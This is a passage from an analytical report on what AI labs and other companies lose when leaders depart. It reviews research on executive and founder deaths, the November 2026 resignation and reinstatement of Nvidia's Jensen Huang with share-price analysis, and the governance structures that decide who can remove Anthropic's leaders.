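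Unlike Jenter and colleagues, Quigley and colleagues did not subtract normal price movements, so the increases they found may only reflect shares becoming more volatile. They cite research suggesting that the market as a whole had not become much more volatile, but their figures for chairmen who were not also chief executives provide a better check. After those chairmen died, the average movement rose from 2.44% to 4.38% between the first two periods, then stayed about the same at 4.29% in the third. The early increase for chief executives may therefore have had a general cause, but the later one seems particular to them.

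Investors may also allow for the loss of a leader before it happens. *Do Markets Price CEOs Health Hazards?* (2023) covers almost 3,000 listed companies in ten European countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. It uses football matches, which spread the virus, to predict infections around each company's headquarters. Where infections were higher, shares fell more at companies whose chief executives were more likely to die of the disease.

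If investors already think a listed AI lab may dismiss its leader, the fall in its share price on the day of the dismissal could understate how much the company depends on that leader. Suppose that losing the leader would reduce the company's value by 10%, and that a public quarrel has convinced investors there is a 40% chance of a dismissal. The price will already have fallen by about 4%, and the dismissal will take off only the remaining 6%.

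### Managers forced out under the Nazis

Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021) studied Jewish executives whom companies in Germany forced out after the Nazis took power, for a reason unrelated to their work. According to Jenter and colleagues, the study found that the expulsions reduced the companies' share prices, dividends and return on assets.

This is evidence that losing executives can harm a company even when nobody has died and the company was not already failing. But the expulsions differ greatly from a board's decision to replace one person. They were part of a campaign of persecution, so these managers had no chance to rally staff and investors and return to their jobs, as Altman did. Persecution also drove Jewish managers out of other companies, which probably made it harder to find replacements with similar experience.

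Sauvagnat and Schivardi (2024), whom Jenter and colleagues cite, found that executives' deaths harmed Italian companies only where the local labour market offered few suitable managers. AI labs can recruit worldwide, but very few people have run a leading one, and most of them still run competitors.

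## What the loss of founders and star scientists does to young and research-heavy organisations

Economists have studied the deaths of chief executives at public companies, but most leading AI labs are far younger than those companies, and founders still run many of them. Their researchers can also leave as a group, as several senior OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic. Studies of startups, scientists and inventors may therefore be a better guide to what a lab would lose with its leader. The main weakness of these studies is that most of the startups had only a handful of employees, while the largest labs have thousands.

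### When a founder dies

*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the data came from the tax accounts of 73,000 companies that started between 1999 and 2015. The study counted anyone who owned at least 10% of a company when it began as an entrepreneur. It compared changes at each company after the death with changes at companies that had not lost a founder.

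The deaths did large and lasting damage. Small startups often closed, while larger ones mostly survived, but their sales fell by about 60% on average. Even companies more than eight years old suffered a large and persistent fall in sales.

Any sudden change of leader disrupts a small company, even if the successor is just as good. To separate this disruption from the effect of losing a founder, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their companies with the deaths of those who had not. The founders' deaths did much more harm. The harm was smaller when the founder had invested money but had not worked in the company, so founders' work seems to have mattered more than their capital.

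An earlier version of the research, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), covers only 205 deaths of majority owners but gives more detail. The damage was greater in industries with highly educated founders, heavy research spending and fast-growing sales, traits that fit AI well. But Becker and Hvide found no effect in the largest fifth of companies, those with more than about eight employees. They thought these companies might vary too much for an effect to show up. The published study has a much larger sample, but most new Norwegian companies are tiny, so its "larger" startups are probably still small.

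When these companies' founders died, their shares passed to heirs, so the companies lost an owner as well as a manager. But a founder whom the board dismisses keeps their shares.

### The rest of the founding team

Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, extended the question to everyone who worked at a startup in its first year. In US Census Bureau data they found about 25,000 startups where one of these people had died at 60 or younger. They matched each with a startup of the same age, industry, state and legal form that had no such death. In most cases they counted the three best-paid people who had been there from the start as founders, and they called the other first-year employees early joiners.

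The table shows the estimated change over the five years after a death, relative to the matched companies.

| Outcome | Founder died | Early joiner died |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, company up to 5 years old | −25% | −6% |
| Employment, company 6 to 11 years old | −24% | −10% |
| Revenue, company up to 5 years old | −29% | −6% |
| Revenue, company 6 to 11 years old | −28% | −10% |
| Employment, young companies that survived | −6.9% | −3.5% |

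Founders' deaths look much worse in the first four rows mainly because many of the companies closed. Losing a founder made a startup about 26% more likely to close within a year, while losing an early joiner made it only 2% more likely. Suppose 100 equally large companies each lose a founder. If 20 of them close and the other 80 shrink by 7%, total employment falls by about 26%, even though the typical survivor is only slightly smaller.

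A leading AI lab is unlikely to close because one person has gone, so the figure for surviving companies is probably the better guide. It is also closer to the modest share-price losses that Jenter and colleagues found after young founders of listed companies died. But survivors may be unusually resilient, which would make the loss look too small. Choi and colleagues checked for this and found that the surviving companies had grown no faster before the death than the companies they were matched with.

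The losses had not faded after ten years, whereas companies recovered within a few years when someone who had joined in the second year died. Choi and colleagues argue that this is because the first team works out a company's routines and practices, and much of this knowledge stays in their heads. If they are right, a lab would lose more when a founder left with long-standing colleagues than when the same number of recent recruits resigned.

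The effect of losing a founder was about as large at companies aged six to eleven as at younger ones. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is well within the age range in which losing a founder still does damage, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, is at the upper end. But the effect was larger where five or fewer members of the first team remained, which suggests that a big team offers some protection.

The Norwegian study found that research-heavy companies suffer more from such losses, but the American study by Choi and colleagues found no difference between high-tech industries and others. It did find that losing an early joiner did more harm in industries that employ many graduates. The American sample is far larger, so the Norwegian result is weak grounds for expecting an AI lab to suffer more than other young companies.

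### How easily a company can find a replacement

Sauvagnat and Schivardi (2023), in *Are Executives in Short Supply?*, asked whether the harm depends on the supply of possible successors. They used Italian social security records from 2005 to 2015 to identify executives who died before the age of about 60, including many below the rank of chief executive. They treated each industry in each commuting area as a separate labour market, because executives tend to stay in the same industry and area when they change jobs. They compared companies in thin markets, which had few executives, with companies in thick ones.

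Return on assets, which averaged 4%, fell by about 0.8 percentage points in the year of the death and the three years after it. It fell by 1.8 points in thin markets, where replacements were hard to find, and hardly changed in thick ones. Sauvagnat and Schivardi conclude that the executives' special knowledge of their own companies mattered little, since companies that could easily hire someone else did not suffer. This differs from Choi and colleagues' explanation, perhaps because the Italian companies were about 17 years old on average and had had time to turn their founders' knowledge into routines.

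Sauvagnat and Schivardi use a simple model of the search for a successor. A company with no executive hires the first candidate who is good enough to be worth having. It keeps receiving applications, and replaces the new executive if someone turns up who is better by enough to justify the cost. It stops looking once the executive's quality, measured as the profit they add, reaches b*:

b* = B − (r + δ)C

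B is the quality of the best possible candidate, C is the cost of replacing an executive, r is the discount rate, and δ is the rate at which executives die. The formula does not include the number of candidates who apply, so a thin market makes the search longer but does not lower the standard the company eventually reaches.

The Italian data fit this account. In thin markets, the executives hired after a death had less education and experience and were more likely to leave within a few years. Profitability took four years to return to its earlier level. Several generations of AI models could come out in that time, so even a temporary decline might push a lab out of the leading group.

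There are probably very few candidates to run a leading AI lab. Few people have run one, and senior people at competing labs often hold valuable shares that they would lose by leaving early. Hiring from competitors is easier in California, where several of the labs are based, because the state refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

A board can also promote a deputy instead of hiring from outside. About a third of newly appointed executives in the Italian data came from inside the company. A lab's deputies already know its models, staff and investors, so a board with a capable one may depend much less on the outside market for executives. But the chief executive has often picked the deputies, and they may share the same view of the risks. A board that dismisses a leader on safety grounds needs a successor who can run the lab and will run it more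 cautiously, and fewer people meet both conditions.

### When a team loses its best researcher

A lab's output also depends on small groups of researchers, and losing a leading member may hurt a group even if it doesn't hurt the company as a whole. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists who were still active and had worked with an average of 47 coauthors each. After a death, the coauthors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, showed a lasting fall of 5 to 8% relative to that of similar scientists.

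Azoulay and colleagues think the coauthors' output fell because they had lost a source of ideas, rather than a patron who helped them get grants. Output fell furthest among coauthors who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's own. The drop was no larger when the scientist had been well connected to the main public funding agency.

Inventors' teams show a similar pattern. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American patents and tax records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. It compared their former co-inventors with those of living inventors of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4% less, and their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15%.

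Other inventors at the same employer who had never shared a patent with the inventor who died suffered no comparable loss, so general disruption at the company was not the cause. The more closely two inventors had worked together, the more the survivor lost. Jaravel and colleagues also found that partnerships became more valuable with experience, so a lab cannot restore a broken team simply by hiring an equally talented researcher.

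Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new employer after their company went bankrupt, and that those who did became more productive. When a lab's leader leaves with a close team, the lab may lose the team's working relationships as well as its people, and a competitor may gain both.

A star's departure can also make room for new ideas. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists after their deaths. Papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, enough to make up for the collaborators' lost output within five years. These newcomers published about 38% more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1%, but no more little-cited papers than before.

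The newcomers mostly came from other fields. Azoulay and colleagues think these outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The dead scientists do not seem to have blocked them by controlling money or journals, but fewer outsiders came in where the star's close collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication.

Something similar could happen in an AI lab whose founder has long favoured one line of research. But the newcomers in this study entered an academic field, where anyone with a grant could pursue a different idea. Inside a lab, a researcher needs computing power that the new leader controls, and outsiders with better ideas might take those ideas to a competitor. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to fields such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates research in a few large teams. In this respect,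 frontier AI is more like particle physics than like most of biology.

### When investors replace the founder

A company that loses a leader to death has not chosen the timing or the successor, but venture capital investors, who buy stakes in startups and often help run them, can choose both when they replace a founder.

Startups that replaced a founder did worse than those that did not, but, as with dismissals at larger companies, the trouble may have come before the replacement. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) addresses this problem by using changes made between 1995 and 2016 to the laws of 14 American states on non-compete agreements, which stop people who leave a company from working for a competitor. When a state makes these agreements harder to enforce, startups can hire from a larger pool of outside executives, and investors can replace founders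 more easily. Because an individual startup's troubles do not cause the change in the law, the change helps separate the effect of replacing a founder from the effect of earlier trouble.

Suppose, for illustration, that after such a change the proportion of startups that replace a founder rises from 20% to 30%, and the proportion that succeed rises from 10% to 11%. If the law affected success only through replacements, then 10 extra replacements per 100 startups produced one extra success, so each replacement raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points on average.

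When Ewens and Marx used the legal changes in this way, the result reversed, and replacing founders improved performance. The method assumes that the laws did not help or hurt startups in other ways. That assumption is open to doubt, because a change in non-compete law also affects how easily startups can hire engineers and competitors can poach them.

Even if the finding is right, the average startup in this research was very different from a leading lab. Ewens and Marx cite figures for more than 22,000 venture-backed startups, of which 75% ended up worth nothing and only 0.39% sold or listed for $500 million or more. The board of a successful lab has much more to lose by replacing its founder than the board of a startup that will probably fail anyway. The *Internet Appendix of "Founder Replacement and Startup Performance"* also notes that some replaced founders stay at the company, where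 they can presumably help the successor. A leader whom the board has just dismissed as reckless is less likely to do so.

Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, suggests that both the most and the least successful startups replace their founders, but for different reasons. Among 4,172 Danish startups, those that replaced a founder were much more likely to fail, but the ones that survived grew considerably faster. Chen attributes this to poor matches between founders and businesses. A good business with a weak founder can attract a more able manager, while an able founder at a poor business is replaced by someone less able. A board could therefore learn little about its own case from an average across both groups.

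Losing a manager to a better job elsewhere seems to do more harm. Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, studied young British companies whose managers had more attractive alternatives because a government policy supported businesses in nearby areas. When senior managers left, the companies' performance fell significantly. The startups in Ewens and Marx's study, by contrast, replaced founders when better candidates became available. Together with the Italian results, this suggests that a board should worry more about losing a founder before it has a good successor than about the loss itself.

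### AI labs that lost their leaders

Some AI labs have lost leaders without a fight over removal, most clearly small labs whose founders went to larger companies. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three founders of Inflection, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use its models.

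Less than two weeks earlier, Inflection had released a new model that it compared with OpenAI's GPT-4. Afterwards it kept its chatbot, Pi, running and turned to selling AI services to businesses under a new chief executive, Sean White. Later that year White said the company was no longer trying to compete to build the most advanced models.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, also lost its founders. In August 2024 Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas returned to Google with part of the research team, and Google paid to license the company's technology. Most of the staff stayed, and the service, which had millions of users, kept running. But the company stopped training its own large models from scratch and built on other developers' models instead.

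Both companies could still run a product, but neither remained a frontier lab. Training advanced models had become extremely expensive, and the founders may have left because their companies could not afford to keep up, so their exit may have been partly a result of the decline rather than its cause. Each company also lost many of its researchers at the same time as its founders, so nobody can tell how much damage the founders' exit would have done alone. The financial loss is hard to measure too, because investors received money from licence payments in the same deal that took the founders away.

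OpenAI has lost many senior people and remained a leading lab. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, left in May 2024, and Jakub Pachocki, already a senior researcher there, took over his role. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her departure that September, on the same day as the chief research officer and another research leader. A week later OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. It released GPT-5, its next flagship model, in August 2025. At least eleven more senior people left between April and July 2026, and OpenAI kept releasing models that ranked among the strongest available.

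OpenAI was better placed than Inflection to absorb these losses. By the time Murati left, it had more than a thousand employees, including experienced researchers who could fill the vacant jobs. Sutskever and Murati each founded a new lab and recruited some former colleagues, but far fewer than had threatened to follow Altman in 2023.

The exits harmed OpenAI's safety work more than its ability to build models. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who resigned in the same week, had led a team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. A lab can therefore stay commercially strong after losing a leader while its safety work suffers, and the loss would not show in its valuation or its next model.

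OpenAI's continued success does not prove that these people were easy to replace. A model released a few months after someone leaves may rest on years of their work, and the most recent departures may not have had their full effect yet. Nobody knows how much better OpenAI would have done if they had stayed. They also largely chose when to leave, which gave some of them a chance to hand over their work. Above all, Altman remained chief executive throughout, so investors and staff who had backed him had no reason to leave.

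## Nvidia's loss and recovery of Jensen Huang in November 2026

Nvidia, the dominant maker of the chips that train and run AI models, lost its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 and took him back eleven days later. Although Nvidia is not an AI lab, its share price gives a rare daily record of how investors reacted when a founder in the AI industry left and then returned. Inflection, Character.AI and OpenAI had no listed shares when their senior people left, so there is no similar record for them.

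Huang also lacked the voting control that protects Elon Musk at SpaceX. Nvidia's directors accepted his resignation, refused his offer to return and hired a search firm to find a successor. They clearly had the formal power to do this, so the case is mostly about whether they could keep him out in practice.

### Eleven days without Huang

Huang, 63, had led Nvidia since its founding in 1993. He resigned after reports of extramarital relationships, including one with Alice Huang, an unrelated former executive at Megaspeed. American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, had helped China get round export restrictions. Varghese, in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, cites a New York Times report that US officials had concluded Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denied the allegations,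 and the US attorney general said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion.

The board had been preparing to oust Huang before he resigned, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026). On 12 November Nvidia announced that he had stepped down as president, chief executive and director. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. A committee of independent directors began investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang.

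Over the following weekend, news outlets reported that Huang had discussed a return with confidants. On 17 November he said publicly that he would be willing to return. The same day, Jones told investors that the directors had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. More than 200,000 people, including Musk and some current and former Nvidia staff, signed a letter asking the directors to reconsider. On 20 November President Trump said that Nvidia should rehire Huang "if they were smart".

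The board reinstated him on 23 November, again unanimously. Nvidia's announcement said the directors did so because meetings with Huang had satisfied them about his candour and ability to lead, and because input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident he posed no national security risk. Trump claimed credit, saying "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

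### The share price, day by day

On 12 November Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% soon after trading opened but closed down 4.3%, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026) reports. The table compares each closing price with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The last column is a simple abnormal return, which assumes Nvidia's shares normally move one for one with the index.

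| Date | News about Nvidia | Closing price | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov | Huang's resignation | $166.19 | −4.3% | −0.4% | −4.0 |
| 13 Nov | | $162.85 | −2.0% | −0.4% | −1.6 |
| 16 Nov | Report that the board is not considering his return | $156.14 | −4.1% | −1.9% | −2.2 |
| 17–19 Nov | Strong results; board refuses his offer | $145.98 | −6.5% | −3.2% | −3.3 |
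| 20 Nov | Reports of an accounting inquiry | $125.53 | −14.0% | −3.7% | −10.3 |
| 23 Nov | Huang's reinstatement | $165.05 | +31.5% | +4.7% | +26.8 |
| 24 Nov | | $155.38 | −5.9% | −0.5% | −5.4 |

A fall as large as the one on 12 November would not have been unusual that month even if Huang had stayed. A week earlier the shares had dropped 9.2% in a day, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026). The rise on 23 November, however, was Nvidia's largest in one day since 2003, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The shares opened at $165.57, moments after the announcement, and closed within a dollar of that price, so there is little doubt that the news caused most of the rise.

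Nvidia's shares probably swing more than the S&P 500. If they normally move twice as much, the abnormal gain on 23 November shrinks from 26.8% to 22%, and the abnormal loss on 20 November from 10.3% to 6.6%. The figure for 12 November hardly changes.

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a closer match for Nvidia because it tracks chip companies, fell by almost 11% on 20 November, and Nvidia's competitor AMD fell by more than 13%, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Most of Nvidia's 14% fall that day was therefore part of a sharp fall across chip shares.

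Nvidia had already fallen well behind the same index. It lost 22% between 6 and 19 November, while the index barely changed. Readings in two Chinese outlets, National Business Daily (2026) and TMTPost, imply that the index stood at about 9,360 on the first date and 9,420 on the second.

The index rose 14.0% on 23 November, Jung (2026) reports for the South Korean site iNews24. Adjusting for that rise leaves Nvidia with an abnormal gain of 17.5%. The adjustment probably subtracts too much, because Nvidia is in the index and its news also lifted its suppliers and customers. Nvidia alone gained about $960 billion that day, almost half of the total increase in value of the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. An event study assumes that the market's movement is separate from the company's news, which was plainly not true here.

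### Why the return moved the price more than the exit

Huang's resignation lowered Nvidia's share price by $7.54 on the day, and his return raised it by $39.52, about five times as much. If the price reflected only his value relative to a successor, the two moves should have been about the same size.

Percentages exaggerate the contrast slightly, because a gain of 31.5% only reverses a loss of 24%. The main reason for the gap is probably that investors changed their minds gradually about whether Huang would be in charge. Suppose that Nvidia is worth 100 with Huang and 75 without him:

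Price = 100 − 25 × (probability that he is gone for good)

If scandal reports persuade investors that there is a 40% chance he will go, the price drops to 90 before he resigns. When he resigns, investors may still see a 40% chance that he will return, so the price falls only 5.6% that day, to 85. If the board's refusals then cut the chance of a return to 10%, the price falls to 77.5. When he comes back, it rises 29% to 100.

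These invented figures were chosen to come close to the real ones, and other combinations would fit as well. But the days around the resignation do follow this pattern. On 9 November, three days before the resignation, Nvidia was down 3.9% during trading while the chip index was up 6.4%. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) describes a five-day loss up to 13 November, and more than half of that loss came before Nvidia announced the resignation. Investors may have been learning of the scandal then, although some of the fall could have had another cause.

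There is also some evidence that investors hoped for his return. Nvidia's shares fell another 4.1% on 16 November, when CNBC reported that the board was not considering reinstating him, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026). The company announced excellent results on the evening of 17 November, and its shares rose in late trading. They lost that gain the next day, after Jones had ruled out reinstatement. However, other chip shares also fell on 16 November, including AMD's by 5.6%, and on 18 November the investment firm Muddy Waters announced a bet that Nvidia's shares would fall.

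Bad news about the company is another possible explanation for the slide. Besides the Muddy Waters announcement, investors learned more about suspected chip smuggling to China, and reports emerged on 20 November that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounts. This news may help explain why the price was so low on the eve of Huang's return, but it does not explain the jump, because the SEC, the FBI, California's attorney general and several congressional committees were all still investigating on 23 November.

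Relief about government policy is harder to rule out. The announcement of Huang's return also said that senior officials saw no national security risk, and Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him. Investors might have welcomed those assurances whoever ran the company. But members of Congress from both parties responded by calling for tighter limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China, and the Democrats had just swept the midterm elections.

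AMD competes with Nvidia in AI chips and also faces export controls, so a general easing of policy should have helped it too. Its shares rose 6.9% on 23 November and those of Broadcom, another competitor, rose 3.0%, both far less than the chip index. On the day Huang resigned, when Nvidia fell, AMD had gained 5.9% and Broadcom 5.5%. Investors apparently expected competitors to take more business from Nvidia without Huang than with him. The official assurances may still have mattered, but if so, they mattered mostly to Nvidia.

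Part of the value that investors recovered may have come from the president's favour. Huang has a close personal relationship with Trump, and a successor would have had to build one. This relationship is commercially valuable because Nvidia needs permission to sell its best products abroad, but it is little evidence of how well Huang manages engineers.

### How much was Huang worth?

Two days after the resignation, The Irish Times' *An affair, a superstar chief executive and Nvidia's key-man risk* (2026) reported an estimate by Dan Ives, an analyst known for his optimism about technology shares, that Nvidia was worth 25% to 30% less without Huang. The table compares this estimate with the measured moves, with each gain converted into the loss it would reverse.

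| Measure | Implied loss without Huang |
|---|---|
| Day of the resignation, against the S&P 500 | 4% |
| 11 to 20 November, against the S&P 500 | 20% |
| 6 to 19 November, against the chip index | 22% |
| Day of the return, against the chip index | 13% |
| Day of the return, against the S&P 500 | 20% |
| Day of the return, unadjusted | 24% |
| Ives's estimate | 25–30% |

All the measured figures are below Ives's range, but they do not rule it out. If investors still saw a one-in-five chance of Huang's return on 20 November, a measured loss of 20% would imply a loss of 25% from a departure that everyone knew was permanent.

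*Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) treats Nvidia's whole gain on 23 November as Huang's value, but some of it came from the wider rebound. Subtracting the S&P 500's rise leaves roughly $800 billion, and subtracting the chip index's rise leaves a little over $500 billion. Nvidia gave back about $235 billion the next day.

A loss of around a fifth seems the fairest estimate, though it includes the value of political favour and perhaps some panic. It is still far more than one would expect from the research on sudden deaths, given a very large company with a long-serving chief executive in his sixties. Nvidia is only one company, and this was a scandal rather than a death, but the episode weakens the argument that a huge valuation protects an AI company from depending on its founder.

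The usual event-study window would have missed most of this, since the abnormal returns from 12 to 16 November add up to only about −8%. A short window works when a death settles the matter in one day, but Huang's departure was still unsettled more than a week later.

### The sceptics' reply

Many investors and analysts doubted that so much could depend on one man. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and that its forecast for the next quarter also beat expectations. Analysts still called Nvidia the "clear leader" in AI chips after Huang left, according to Revell's *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI'* (2026). On this view, the company's business was the same on 11, 20 and 23 November, and only investors' mood had changed.

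An Allianz strategist similarly attributed the 24 November fall in technology shares to sentiment about data-centre spending and inflation "rather than a deterioration in fundamentals" (quoted in Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound*, 2026).

The sceptics are right that investors were unusually nervous in those weeks. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) describes them selling technology shares as they tried to judge whether enthusiasm for AI had peaked. But strong quarterly results are weak evidence about Huang's importance to Nvidia, because he was in charge throughout that quarter and customers order such chips well in advance. Most of Nvidia's value lies in future profits from chips it hasn't designed yet, and a change of leader could alter those profits without affecting current sales.

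The distinction may not matter much to a board in the short run, because directors cannot easily tell shareholders that a one-fifth fall in the share price is only sentiment. Nvidia was highly profitable and did not need to sell shares. The same fall in value would hurt an AI lab much sooner if the lab pays for its computing by raising money every few months.

### Do investors now expect a rescue?

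A put is a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price, which protects them if its market price falls. Investors call their belief that the US Federal Reserve will step in when markets drop the "Fed put". d'Assier (2026), in *Jensen Huang and the founder put*, asks whether they now believe something similar about founders. Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023 and Huang to Nvidia in 2026, so investors may start to treat an important founder's dismissal as temporary and buy the shares when they fall.

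d'Assier finds that Nvidia's share price fits this idea but does not prove it, because a general rebound in chip shares would look much the same. As evidence that investors saw the exit as Nvidia's problem alone, d'Assier also points out that AMD and Broadcom each gained more than 18% in the week Huang resigned. That figure needs care. AMD was already up almost 11% during trading on 9 November, in a broad chip rally three days before the resignation.

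The price jump on 23 November is evidence against a strong founder put at the time. If investors had confidently expected a rescue, the price would have held up after the resignation and risen little on the reinstatement. The modest fall on 12 November is consistent with some hope of a return, but most of that hope had apparently gone by 20 November. If a founder put exists, investors probably learned to expect a rescue from this episode, and the effect would show up the next time a board dismisses a famous founder.

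Its effect on that board would be mixed. The shares might fall less on the day, which would make the dismissal look less damaging. But investors, staff and customers who expect the founder back would have little reason to commit to a successor, which would make the successor's job harder. d'Assier worries mainly that the board's authority becomes less certain once outsiders assume that pressure can reverse its decisions.

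### A board under pressure

Nvidia's board began with the advantages of a respected interim chief executive, record revenue, an independent chair and unanimous directors. Staff signed the letter asking for Huang's return, but they were not reported to have threatened mass resignation, as OpenAI's staff had. The directors still reversed themselves six days after publicly refusing him, before finishing their own investigation.

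Jeremy Roberts, a research director at the advisory firm Infotech, told Hong that the case shows even independent boards cannot rein in founders. That is the natural reading, but the directors' account is not absurd. They were concerned about candour and national security, they met Huang several times, and the government told them something that eased their concern about national security. The board also watched Huang more closely after his return than it had before. It kept Jones as chair, set up a committee on national security and export controls, and began recruiting a chief compliance officer.

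Outsiders cannot tell how much the share price, the letter or the president influenced the directors. Steve Sosnick, a strategist at Interactive Brokers, said it would be "impossible to know" how much the administration or shareholders had intervened. But the order of events suggests that political pressure mattered. The directors had resisted the letter and a falling share price, and gave way only after the president had openly joined in and officials had addressed the security question.

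Trump's role also means that a board may have to consider the government as well as its investors and staff. A government that depends on a company's technology may want a particular person in charge, and it can grant or withhold export permits and contracts, or open or drop investigations. The leading AI labs are now important enough to face this kind of pressure, and officials could press for a leader's removal as easily as for a return.

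The dispute at Nvidia was about personal conduct and national security, not AI safety, which limits its comparison with a safety dispute at an AI lab. Officials could reassure the directors that Huang was not a security risk, but no outside body could settle as quickly whether a chief executive is being reckless with a powerful model. Investors also had no reason to think that Kress would sell fewer chips than Huang. If a lab's board dismissed a leader on safety grounds, it would probably choose a successor who releases models more slowly, and the lab's shares would fall for that reason as well as for the loss of the leader.

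## Who can legally remove the leaders of the main AI labs

When Jensen Huang offered to return after resigning from Nvidia in November 2026, the directors could at first refuse because he did not have the votes to replace them. Sam Altman is in a similar legal position at OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg could replace any board that dismissed him from Meta, and nobody can dismiss Elon Musk from SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, unless he votes for it. Dario Amodei's position at Anthropic is between those of Altman and the other two, because he and his co-founders control some but not most of the board seats.

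### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, and shareholders choose the other three in a general vote that the founders control.

The trust's power comes from a single share, called Class T. According to Anthropic's prospectus, this share generally lets the trust elect and remove its four directors, but carries no claim on profits and no vote on other shareholder business. The trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to persuade their four directors to do it, or replace them with people who would.

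Anthropic says it created the trust because public benefit corporation status alone does not make directors directly accountable to anyone except shareholders.

One of the trust's five seats is empty. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

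None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be good at judging whether Amodei is being honest with them, but less able to judge whether a new model is too dangerous. To assess a model's danger, they would probably rely on experts, many of whom work for Anthropic. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust's original 2023 design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the design let trustees request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company could withhold some of it, such as confidential customer data.

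The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must give the board's nominating committee advance notice of an appointment (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do the committee's work, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls its board. Advance notice gives the founders a chance to argue against a trustee they expect to be hostile, though not a veto.

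Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Zinner also notes that filling one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval. If the founders or the rest of the board must give that approval, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own.

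The founders' power comes from another single share, Class F, which belongs to a company owned by seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, no matter how many shares Anthropic issues later. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Based on Lichtenberg's figures, the seven together hold roughly a tenth of the company through these shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but that would not reduce the Class F vote.

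The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann, whom Anthropic has often called a co-founder, has no say over the share.

Four of the seven founders, acting together, can decide who fills the three seats. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the votes of the Class A shares, the ordinary voting shares that the public can buy. Public investors, who normally cannot affect the result, would then decide it. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes went to one candidate, 60% of the Class F votes would too, and the candidate would win with 60% of the total.

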